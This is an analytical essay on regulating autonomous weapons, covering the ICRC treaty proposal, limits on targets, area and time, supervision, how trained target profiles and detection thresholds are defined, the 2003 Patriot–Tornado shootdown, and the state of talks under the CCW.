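In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC asks states to adopt a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only military objectives by nature, meaning inherently military objects such as tanks, warships and military radars. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and limit the area they search, how long they stay active and how many attacks they make. It would also require that, as far as feasible, a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

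Governments have discussed several of these limits for years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the government experts' 2023 report called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also mentions the number of attacks and a "defined perimeter". Neither this draft nor the ICRC's paper gives a figure in square kilometres, hours or strikes, so for now each government has to set any exact figure for its own army. Later drafts dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the November 2026 review conference left open whether future measures will be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

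### A bus that stops being a target

Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a hotel by use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. Once the troops leave, the hotel can become civilian again within an hour, with no change in how it looks.

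The ICRC's August 2026 paper gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. Suppose a commander activates a drone at 10:00 to attack buses of this type. The soldiers get off at 10:30, and at 11:00 the drone finds the bus with families on board. Even if the network identifies the bus perfectly, the drone will kill civilians. More training pictures of buses would not help, because the mistake is about what the bus is being used for. A tank is much less likely to change its legal status in that hour.

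Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers. Fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature therefore reduces ordinary false positives, although engineers still have to turn a category such as "tank" into training pictures.

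Limiting a weapon to military vehicles such as tanks doesn't ensure that a target remains lawful. A tank that burned out last week still has the shape of a tank, but destroying it again may offer no military advantage. An enemy can also move its soldiers in vans, which the weapon would have to ignore. The army using the weapon would need other weapons for them, and would face growing pressure to relax the limit as more of the enemy's traffic came to look civilian.

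### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC's August 2026 paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording resembles the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would also cover a weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way, such as by shape or body heat.

The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status often depends on things that sensors can't reliably detect. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is still protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft, and the two acts may look the same on camera. Soldiers also have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that understand a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States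 take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier can become a protected person within seconds.

This problem is worse when an army uses many weapons at once. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or unconsciousness might strike many soldiers who were already out of the fight. The ICRC argues that this could break the rule against conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The August paper adds that armed groups and criminals might obtain such weapons, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

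The proposed rule would allow a drone to kill a tank's crew of four because its sensor responded to the tank, but not to kill a soldier walking beside it. Anyone who thinks that a machine should never kill a person whom no human has chosen will find this arbitrary. The distinction makes more sense as a protection against error. An armoured vehicle in enemy service normally remains a lawful target, but the weapon would have to interpret a walking soldier's posture to determine whether an attack was lawful.

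Even on that ground, the ban doesn't protect a crew that has climbed out of its tank and is standing beside it with raised hands. A drone strike on the tank may kill them without violating the ban. A short time limit or a supervisor with a working radio link would do more to protect them. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that this isn't enough to address the other concerns.

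### Counting wrongful attacks

Limits on place and time reduce how many civilian objects the weapon has a chance to misidentify. A rough estimate of the expected number of wrongful attacks is

$W \approx d \times A \times T \times f$

Here $d$ is the number of civilian objects the weapon meets per square kilometre per hour, $A$ is the area in square kilometres, $T$ is the time in hours and $f$ is the false positive rate. The result can't exceed the number of munitions the weapon carries.

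Suppose the weapon encounters 0.5 civilian objects per square kilometre per hour and wrongly labels 1% of them as targets. If it searches 10 square kilometres for 2 hours, it encounters 10 civilian objects, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.1, or about one every ten missions. If a weapon with the same network searches 100 square kilometres for 10 hours, it encounters 500 civilian objects, and the expected number is 5.

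The next table adds a false positive rate of 30%, to cover the case where engineers know only that the rate is between 1% and 30%. The table leaves out the limit on munitions.

| Mission | Civilian objects met | Wrongful attacks at 1% | Wrongful attacks at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 10 hours | 500 | 5 | 150 |
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Any size, no civilian objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

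The smaller mission reduces the worst case from 150 wrongful attacks to 3, even though the engineers know no more about the network than they did on the large one. A weapon with two warheads could make at most 2. Where there are no civilian objects, there can be no wrongful attacks, even if the network labels everything it sees as a tank.

An army that has to meet the strong precautionary principle's burden of proof may be unable to show that its neural network rarely makes mistakes, but may be able to show that a stretch of sea is empty. Patrols and radar can provide that evidence, which doesn't depend on how the network reacts to unfamiliar pictures.

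A cap on munitions is easy to get around if it applies to each weapon separately. Fifty drones with one warhead each can make fifty wrongful attacks, so the cap has to cover the whole operation.

Caps on the area and duration of each mission won't by themselves reduce the civilian harm per tank destroyed. Fifty missions of 10 square kilometres and 2 hours add up to as much searching as one mission of 100 square kilometres and 10 hours. If the traffic is the same everywhere, they also lead to the same 5 wrongful attacks on average and find the same number of tanks. An army that must destroy a fixed number of tanks will fly more missions if each one is capped.

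The benefit comes from the breaks between missions, when a commander can exclude an area that refugees have just entered. If a drone hits a bus on the third mission, the army can ground the drones and look for the fault, whereas on one long mission all five errors could happen before anyone has examined the first. The army will ground them only if it finds out about the bus, which is far from certain behind enemy lines.

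### The same detector on two roads

Choosing a place with fewer civilians changes the proportion of mistakes as well as their number. Let $m$ be the share of vehicles that are military, $s$ the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged vehicles that really are military is

$\dfrac{m s}{m s + (1 - m) f}$

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles on one road are military. A detector that flags 99% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones will flag 99 of each on average, so only half of the vehicles it flags are military. On a second road, 50 of 100 vehicles are military. The same detector will flag an average of 49.5 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones there, so 99% of the vehicles it flags are military.

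To be right 99% of the time on the first road, the detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000, a false positive rate a hundred times lower. Testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, without a single error, to show this by the rule of three, whereas sending the drone to the second road takes only an order.

However, the order's value depends on how well the army knows the traffic. If half the vehicles on the second road were military last week but only a tenth are today, the detector is right about 92% of the time instead of 99%. Nothing in the weapon will reveal the change, because it gives each vehicle the same score as before.

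### What mines show

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, argues that experience with existing weapons can show where limits on autonomy belong. Mines have the longest record. A contact mine at sea can't tell a warship from a ferry, so its false positive rate is in effect 100%. Only limits on where the mine is laid and how long it stays live can protect civilian ships.

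The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) was meant to provide that protection. Unanchored mines had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines as soon as they broke loose. States also had to remove their mines after the war and warn shipping of danger zones they no longer watched, though the warning could wait until "military exigencies" permitted it. The convention banned mines off enemy ports only if their "sole object" was to intercept commercial ships, so a navy could escape the ban by naming any second purpose.

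The convention also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, and that its wording effectively leaves out modern mines that a ship can set off without touching them. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law. The convention is therefore better evidence that states can agree on such limits than that navies will follow them.

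For land mines, states first tried restrictions and then a ban. A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted the mines, but states soon judged it too weak. A stricter version in 1996 required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay live. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, its technical annex allows up to 10% to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and up to 1 in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

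Most states decided that even this left civilians in too much danger, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in victims since then. But states can leave a ban when they feel threatened, and some European states recently withdrew from the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Limits on targets, place and time are harder to enforce for mines than for most drones, because mines are cheap and can stay in the ground for decades, while a small drone's battery may last 15 minutes. The autonomous weapons most like mines are those that lie dormant for weeks until a vehicle passes. Fences and warning signs need people to maintain them, and those people may retreat or die. A limit built into the weapon, such as a battery that runs flat, avoids that problem.

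The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions comes closest to what the ICRC now wants. It exempts some munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which must detect and attack a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Some of these munitions are sensor-fused weapons, which count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The treaty's parties have therefore already accepted a numerical cap on a type of autonomous weapon.

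### Guns that defend ships

Automatic guns on warships and active protection systems on vehicles mostly operate under the proposed limits already. In terms of the formula, they cover a small area and encounter few civilian objects. Hardly any of these objects approach a warship as directly and as fast as a missile does, so the false positive rate is probably low too.

These limits still don't protect whoever is within the area where the weapon can fire. In February 1991 the automatic gun of the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some of the rounds hit the battleship. During an exercise in 1996, the gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. In each case the gun did damage only within a few kilometres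 of its ship, but a friendly ship or aircraft was in that area.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes its proposed rules as in line with current military practice. This makes them easier to accept, but it is weak evidence that armies would follow them when using drones to hunt tanks. A ship's gun only has to defend the ship, so its crew loses nothing by keeping the area small, whereas an army hunting tanks would find fewer of them if it had to search less ground.

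The danger of a wide area depends on the weapon, however. A drone that homes in on a particular military radar's signals may search 100 square kilometres and find hardly anything civilian that resembles its target. For a drone that looks for trucks, 10 square kilometres may be too much. A treaty with a single area limit would be too strict for the first drone or too loose for the second. It would make more sense to limit the expected number of wrongful attacks for the whole operation and let the army choose a combination of target, area and time that stays below that limit. But an army could then argue for a larger area by claiming a lower error rate, which outsiders would find much harder to check than a distance on a map. Fixed maximums for each type of weapon would be cruder but easier to enforce.

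### When the drone is lost or civilians arrive

A boundary works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Without satellite signals, it can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but an undetected wind of 2 metres per second would make that estimate wrong by 1.2 kilometres after ten minutes. If the army has approved a square of 10 square kilometres, the drone could actually be anywhere in an area of about 30 square kilometres, including places that nobody has checked for civilians. Comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, as Ukraine says Russia's V2U does, avoids the need for satellite signals, but snow or shelling may change the ground so much that the comparison fails.

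The battery and a timer still set an outer limit under jamming, but a loose one. A drone that can fly 18 kilometres could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. A timer that disarms it after five minutes shrinks the circle to about 110 square kilometres, which is eleven times the approved area.

The safer design is to disarm the warhead whenever the drone's estimate of its position becomes too uncertain, but an enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the signals. Armies want autonomous drones largely because they keep working under jamming, so they will be reluctant to buy one that disarms when it loses its position. This is probably the most serious weakness of limits on place, since commanders will be most tempted to remove the safeguard when jamming makes it necessary.

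Civilians also move. Suppose an area is empty when the commander activates the weapon, and then one civilian vehicle enters every hour and stays. During a one-hour mission, half a vehicle is present on average. During a two-hour mission, the average is one vehicle and the weapon has twice as long to find it, so the exposure is four times as high. Shortening a mission can therefore reduce exposure more than the simple formula implies, provided that the initial check that the area was empty was accurate. The attack itself may also draw in civilians, because ambulances and relatives head for the site of the first strike.

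The ICRC expects these problems to be worst in and near cities, where soldiers and civilians are close together and the situation changes quickly. Its rule that no civilians may be present would exclude most autonomous attacks there. An evacuation order wouldn't satisfy the rule, because old and sick people often stay behind.

### When can a supervisor still step in?

A supervisor can stop a wrongful attack only if the radio link works, the picture shows what is wrong and there is enough time. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second flags a truck 400 metres away, 20 seconds before impact. The picture takes one second to reach the supervisor, who needs eight seconds to judge it, and the order to cancel takes another second. The drone will then break off with ten seconds to spare. If it flags the truck from 150 metres, it will hit after 7.5 seconds, before the order arrives. Engineers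 could fix this by making the drone circle whenever it finds a target closer than 200 metres.

A supervisor in charge of many drones runs out of time sooner. If five drones each flag a truck from 400 metres at the same moment, the first order to cancel reaches its drone after 10 seconds and the second after 18. The third would arrive after 26 seconds, but by then the other three drones have hit their targets.

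A warship's crew has little time to check the targets of a gun that defends against missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and comes into view 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, and the gun has to fire well before that. The crew can supervise the gun mainly by deciding when to switch on its automatic mode and when to turn it off because friendly aircraft are near. This gives the crew real control over where and when the gun can fire, but it doesn't let them check each target.

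Choosing a place where the detector is usually right can make supervisors less attentive. On the road where it is right 99% of the time, a supervisor may see dozens of correct alarms in a row and start approving them without looking closely. When a false alarm does come, the supervisor is then more likely to approve it than on a road where half the alarms are false.

It also matters what the weapon does when it loses contact with its supervisor. If it attacks unless ordered to stop, jamming prevents the supervisor from stopping it. Requiring a regular signal to keep the weapon armed means that jamming disarms it instead. The weapon is still autonomous, because the signal doesn't pick the target. A military could require the signal for missions near civilians but not for those far out at sea.

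Governments disagree about how much supervision to demand. In March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September, Türkiye said that the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a weapon that nobody can call back would comply if it destroyed itself afterwards.

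The ICRC is stricter. It would accept self-destruction or self-neutralisation in place of supervision only where supervision isn't feasible, and it wants a backup that deactivates the weapon if the first mechanism fails. It also argues that existing law may limit the choice of weapon. If an autonomous weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, the duty to take precautions in attack may require the army to use, where feasible, another weapon that would allow a person to prevent civilian harm.

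## How exactly can a target be defined for a trained system?

Even if a rule allows a drone to attack only tanks, somebody has to define "tank" in a form that the drone's computer can use. That definition is the target profile, the set of sensor patterns that the weapon treats as a target. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by the campaign organisation Article 36, illustrates the idea with landmines. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150 kilograms. A cow matches both profiles, although neither mine is intended for cows.

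Anyone can read a mine's target profile and see that a cow could also set it off. A trained drone's target profile is harder to check this way because it is spread over millions of parameters, and several people shape it long before the flight.

### From an order to a threshold

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy tank battalion from reaching a bridge. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so the army asks for a drone that finds them. The engineers define a target class, "main battle tank", and have to decide whether it includes a self-propelled gun, which also has tracks and a turret, or an unarmed recovery vehicle built on a tank's hull. The class already omits the commander's purpose, because it covers every main battle tank, whether it is heading for the bridge, standing in a museum or serving in the commander's own army.

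To train a system to recognise tanks, annotators mark the tanks in thousands of pictures. They can label only what a picture shows, and they may have to guess when a thermal image is blurred. During training, the system learns to rely on features that nobody chose, and Article 36 warns that an object which triggers a false positive may not look like a tank to a person. Finally, somebody sets the threshold for counting an object as a match. In Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Richard Moyes describes the whole process as several layers of translation and simplification.

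Testers normally count an answer as correct when it matches the annotator's label. Testing can therefore show that a system has learned the boundary of a class badly, but not that the class itself was badly chosen. A class can also go out of date. Colijn and Podar point out that a change in legal definitions can make a trained classifier less accurate, even if the objects look the same.

According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), people choose the target category, build the profile and set the required certainty, while the weapon finds the individual object. The duty to verify targets concerns that individual object, so it isn't enough to establish that rocket launchers are military objectives when the object on the camera could be a lorry.

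Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify targets before launch, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will attack, so part of the verification falls to the machine. The ICRC insists that legal judgements belong to people, who must assess all possible strikes when they activate the weapon. The disagreement affects who is responsible, but both views require a target profile good enough to support a legal judgement. If the software's "tank" profile also matches some tractors, a commander who considered only tanks has not assessed everything the weapon might attack.

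### When a tank is no longer a target

A tank type is one of the easier classes to learn because its appearance is stable, but a tank can look the same after the reason for attacking it has gone. Suppose a drone flags 100 objects and 95 are tanks of the right type. Of those 95, the drone's own army has captured 10, 15 are burnt out, and the enemy has abandoned 5. The enemy is using only the other 65. A test against the tank-type labels would still count 95% of the flagged objects as correct.

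Engineers can recover some of this loss by labelling burnt-out tanks as a separate class, since soot and missing turrets are visible, or by adding a thermal camera to check for a warm engine. But a tank waiting in ambush with its engine off is also cold. Captured tanks are harder to identify, because both armies may use the same type of tank, and a friendly one then differs only in its markings, its radio signals or its position. An abandoned tank may still be worth destroying if the enemy could recover it, but an image of the tank doesn't show whether a recovery crew is on its way.

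Attacking a wreck could harm people salvaging metal from it, and a wreck is not a lawful target if destroying it brings no military advantage.

Some profiles avoid much of this problem by using a feature that depends on what the target is doing. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. According to the manufacturer's description, which Sari cites, it breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. A destroyed radar doesn't transmit, so it can't match the profile, but a destroyed tank can still match a profile based on shape.

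Sari contrasts the Harpy with a system modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with deep learning. In normal use, a pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches for several categories of vehicle by itself, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. Such a weapon would depend on what it had learned about how targets look, and on tracking each vehicle from detection to impact. Sari adds that if the weapon adjusted its own profiles or thresholds, it would be harder to distinguish applying a legal category from redefining it.

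### Why "fighter" is a much harder class

The category "fighter" can't be reliably defined by appearance. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends on conduct and sometimes on intent, and members of many armed groups wear no uniform. An engineer who needs a visible class might therefore define the target as "adult carrying a rifle". That class includes a village policeman and a shepherd guarding a flock, but excludes a fighter steering an attack drone from a laptop.

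Annotators could label this class very accurately, and a network could learn it almost perfectly. It would then pass its tests and still attack the shepherd. More pictures would not help, because they don't show why the person is carrying the rifle.

Under pressure, people may accept even cruder stand-ins. Article 36 recalls the suggestion in American assessments of drone strikes that men of military age who were killed could count as combatants. It warns that the same marker could end up being used to select targets. The Pentagon's own law-of-war manual, which Sari quotes, rules out attacking someone merely for being a military-aged male.

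Even a correctly identified fighter stops being a lawful target once they surrender or injury leaves them defenceless. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment. From above, a soldier moving towards those lines may look like an attacker.

Engineers would need labelled footage of real surrenders and injuries to train a network to recognise them. Little such footage exists, so they would probably hire actors. The resulting network might recognise 99% of the actors' surrenders but only 70% of real ones. A weapon that used this network and attacked every enemy soldier unless it recognised a surrender would attack 30 of every 100 people who were trying to give up.

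A safer design would fire only if it recognised a hostile act, such as shooting. Failing to recognise a surrender would then not normally get anyone killed. But the weapon would also not fire on sleeping soldiers, whom the law allows an army to attack, and it might mistake celebratory gunfire for an attack. These difficulties are a large part of the case for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

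### Choosing the threshold

Even for a visible class such as tanks, somebody has to choose the minimum score at which the drone attacks. The next table shows two settings for a hypothetical drone that sees 100 enemy tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 2 |

At the lower threshold, 90 of the 110 attacks hit tanks, or 82%. The attacks added by lowering the threshold hit tanks less often. Of the 48 vehicles scoring between 0.70 and 0.95, 30 are tanks and 18 are civilian vehicles, so only about 63% are tanks, compared with 97% of those scoring above 0.95.

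The 63% matters more than the 82% because the duty to verify applies to each object. Whether 63% is enough depends on the country. As Sari reports, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and 63% would meet that standard. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", which 63% probably would not meet. The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. None of these standards includes a percentage. Sari thinks it is misguided to look for one fixed level, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

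Proportionality doesn't settle the choice, because it concerns incidental harm from attacks on military targets, and here the drone would be aiming at the civilian vehicles themselves. The percentages also depend on how many civilian vehicles are on the road. With ten times as many, only about one in seven objects in the middle range would be a tank.

Engineers can measure what each threshold does, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful attacks are acceptable. A commander knows the local traffic and what a missed tank might do to the troops, but may be tempted to lower the threshold when the enemy is advancing. It would be better for the officials who approve the weapon to set a minimum threshold, on the advice of lawyers and testers, and to let commanders raise it. The minimum should depend on how much harm a missed target could do, whether another weapon could do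 the job, and how often civilians are likely to be in view. A gun that protects a ship from missiles could reasonably have a lower threshold than a drone hunting tanks near a village.

The conditions of approval should specify the minimum. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.70 requires no retraining or new version of the network, only a change to one number, but in this example it multiplies the wrongful attacks by ten.

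### The Tornado that matched the profile

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Near their route, the crew of an American Patriot battery was watching for missiles. As the second jet began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado.

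The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and a jet coming in to land was within the limits.

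The profile also required that the object not answer an electronic identification signal. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted identification mode because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

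*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American officials blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British account is more convincing because it explains why one broken part was enough to cause the error. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder.

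Much of this applies to learned criteria. A drone trained on every tank in the world, to be ready for any war, may classify more tractors as tanks than one trained for a particular enemy. But a Patriot with a narrower profile, set up only for Iraq's known missiles, might have missed an unexpected one. In either case, a missing signal is weak evidence of hostility, because friendly equipment breaks down and civilians may never have had the equipment to send one.

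This kind of fault is harder to find and fix in a trained network than in written criteria. The Patriot's criteria were written down, so before the war an officer could have compared them with the published speeds and heights for landing at Ali Al Salem and seen that they overlapped. With a trained network, the officer would have had to run recordings of friendly landings through it and count the alarms. That would have been a good test, but only if somebody had thought to include landing aircraft. Retraining the network to fix the fault can also introduce new errors.

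### Fewer targets, but more things to compare them with

The simplest way to tighten a target definition is to shorten the list of targets. If a drone may attack only one type of tank, engineers have fewer boundaries to test and reviewers have fewer categories to judge. Shortening the list of other objects loosens the definition, because the probabilities the network assigns always add up to one, so removing a non-target category can raise the probability assigned to a target.

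In the softmax example from earlier, the raw scores were 4.0 for tank, 2.5 for truck, 1.0 for bus and 0 for background, and tank received a share of 0.77. If engineers delete the truck class and the other scores stay the same, the share for tank becomes

$\dfrac{e^{4.0}}{e^{4.0} + e^{1.0} + e^{0}} \approx 0.94$

With a threshold of 0.9, the drone now attacks an object it would have ignored before. Adding a class for combine harvesters instead, on which the object scores 4.5, lowers the share for tank to 0.34, below the threshold. A careful design therefore lists a few things to attack and many things to recognise and leave alone.

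Requiring two sensors to agree can also help. Suppose a camera wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles and a thermal sensor wrongly flags 2%. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 0.02%. But a large tracked excavator may look like a tank to both. If the thermal sensor also flags half the civilian vehicles that the camera wrongly flags, the joint rate is 0.5%, which is 25 times higher. Requiring agreement also makes the drone miss more real targets. If the sensors independently detect 90% and 80% of tanks, both detect only 72%.

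The Patriot case shows that agreement between indicators can be weak evidence that an object is a valid target. The system's target profile combined flight behaviour with a missing reply to an identification signal, and the Tornado met both conditions by bad luck.

### Can a network refuse what it doesn't know?

No list of classes will be complete, so engineers want the network to reject unfamiliar objects. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) distinguishes three errors. A system may accept an object that belongs to none of its classes, assign a known object to the wrong class, or reject an object it should have recognised. Testers can measure the first error only by showing the system objects that are not on its class list.

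Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft types and then showed it 50 other types. They focused mainly on unfamiliar aircraft that the classifier assigned to a known type with at least 90% confidence. An ordinary confidence threshold accepted 87% of these.

A better image network raised the share of known aircraft that the system correctly identified and accepted from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of these confident mistakes that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. High confidence means only that one known class fits much better than the others, which can happen even when that class fits poorly.

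Chen and colleagues' method checks the proposed class separately from how unusual the picture is overall, then combines the two measures. To check the class, it measures whether the picture is close to the training pictures of that class, whether another class is about as close, and whether most of the nearest training pictures have the same label. It uses the weakest of these three results, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another.

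With these checks, the system accepted only 7% of the confident mistakes. It also rejected 70% of the known aircraft, compared with 48% for the ordinary threshold, so part of the gain came from rejecting more images overall. The comparison is fairer on a larger collection of general photographs, where both methods rejected about a quarter of the known objects. There the ordinary threshold accepted 76% of the confident mistakes and the new method accepted 34%.

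That is a real improvement, but a third of the mistakes still got through. Rejecting real targets is also a problem for weapons. An army whose drones rejected 70% of real tanks would probably switch the check off. It would be more likely to keep the check if the drones could pass doubtful objects to an operator, though jamming may prevent that.

### Lists of things not to attack

Another proposal is to train the weapon to recognise protected objects, such as ambulances, and hold fire when it detects one. Article 36 words the rule as attacking x "unless the proximity of y or z". Engineers then have to build a profile for ambulances as well as one for tanks, and the ambulance profile can fail in the same ways. It may miss an ambulance covered in mud, or a civilian car being used as an ambulance.

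The organisation's main objection is legal. The law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence that they are not, but a list of protected objects could shift the burden onto civilians to look like something on the list. Article 36 also fears misuse of the red cross and red crescent emblems. If soldiers learn that the emblems automatically stop certain weapons, an army might be tempted to paint them on its trucks.

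If engineers add a list of exclusions and change nothing else, the list can only prevent attacks. It becomes dangerous if an army treats it as a reason to broaden the main target profile. For example, a drone that used to attack only tanks might get permission to attack all vehicles except ambulances and buses, which would put a family in a pickup truck at greater risk.

### When the operator can type any target

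All these methods require someone to fix the classes before the weapon is approved. Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, remove that requirement. In one common design, the model turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$ and a phrase into another list $t$, scaled to the same length. The score is their dot product, $s = z \cdot t$, which is higher when the picture and phrase match more closely. An operator could type "truck with a rocket launcher" even if nobody had trained the system on that class.

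In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory to test whether such models could recognise military vehicles. A detector picked out objects matching the word "vehicle", and a second model named each one. The test photographs came from a military collection and showed eight classes of vehicle. At 1,000 metres, the three best models were right 64% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. At 3,000 to 5,000 metres, they were right 28% to 36% of the time.

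These were 2024 models, and current ones are much more capable. The scoring may also have been generous. When models answered in their own words, the researchers accepted whichever name a model used most often for each type of vehicle, so a model that regularly used the wrong name could still get credit.

The effect of wording is more troubling for anyone who has to approve such a weapon. Different keywords changed the detector's confidence scores for the same image, which made it hard to set a threshold. A threshold that works for "tank" may be too loose for "armoured vehicle", although both phrases could describe the same object.

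Asking the models to reason step by step often helped. In one thermal image, the system first called an armoured personnel carrier a tank, but corrected itself after describing the vehicle. But reasoning can also make a mistake sound sensible. In simulated rain, one model misidentified a tank as a boat, citing its "curved hull and the surrounding water".

If operators define targets by typing a phrase, reviewers have no fixed list of classes to check. Even a small vocabulary of 20 vehicles, 10 descriptions and 10 settings gives 2,000 phrases. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% failure rate for each phrase with 95% confidence would take 300 trials without a failure, or about 600,000 in total. An operator could also type "enemy commander" or "suspicious car", and the model would still return a score, although neither phrase describes anything a camera can reliably see.

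One solution is to let people speak or type freely but have hand-written software accept only targets from an approved list. "Stop those tanks" would then select the tested tank profile, and "stop anyone suspicious" would select nothing. Operators would lose the ability to add a new target within minutes, which is much of these models' appeal to an army. Free descriptions could still help an operator search video, as long as the operator then chose the particular target.

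Large models may be used sooner, and less visibly, to teach smaller, specialised ones. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest this because they consider the large models too slow for real-time use. The drone would again have a fixed list of classes, but a large model would have supplied some of the labels. If that model mislabelled tanks as boats in the rain, the small one could learn the same mistake, and a test that used the large model's labels would count the mistake as correct. Reviewers would need a separate set of pictures labelled by people who knew which vehicles were in them.

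## What have governments agreed?

Any government can test a drone for longer, confine it to an empty stretch of sea or refuse to buy it. A treaty could require other governments to do the same, but no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In September 2026, after three years of talks in Geneva, states agreed on a non-binding list of what an agreement might contain. In November they decided to draft the agreement by the end of 2028, but they did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

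### How one state can stop the rest

The talks take place under the CCW. This 1980 convention deals with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains. The convention is only a framework, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, including those on mines and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

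The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, points out that this lets individual great powers block decisions. A small state has the same right, though it would find it harder to withstand pressure from everyone else. The expert group needs consensus to recommend a text, and the parties need it both to give the group a new task and to adopt a protocol, so a state can go along with years of drafting and still block the result.

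Some defend the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which lets any state block a treaty, because a treaty that the main arms producers helped to write is more likely to bind them. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, without a veto, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

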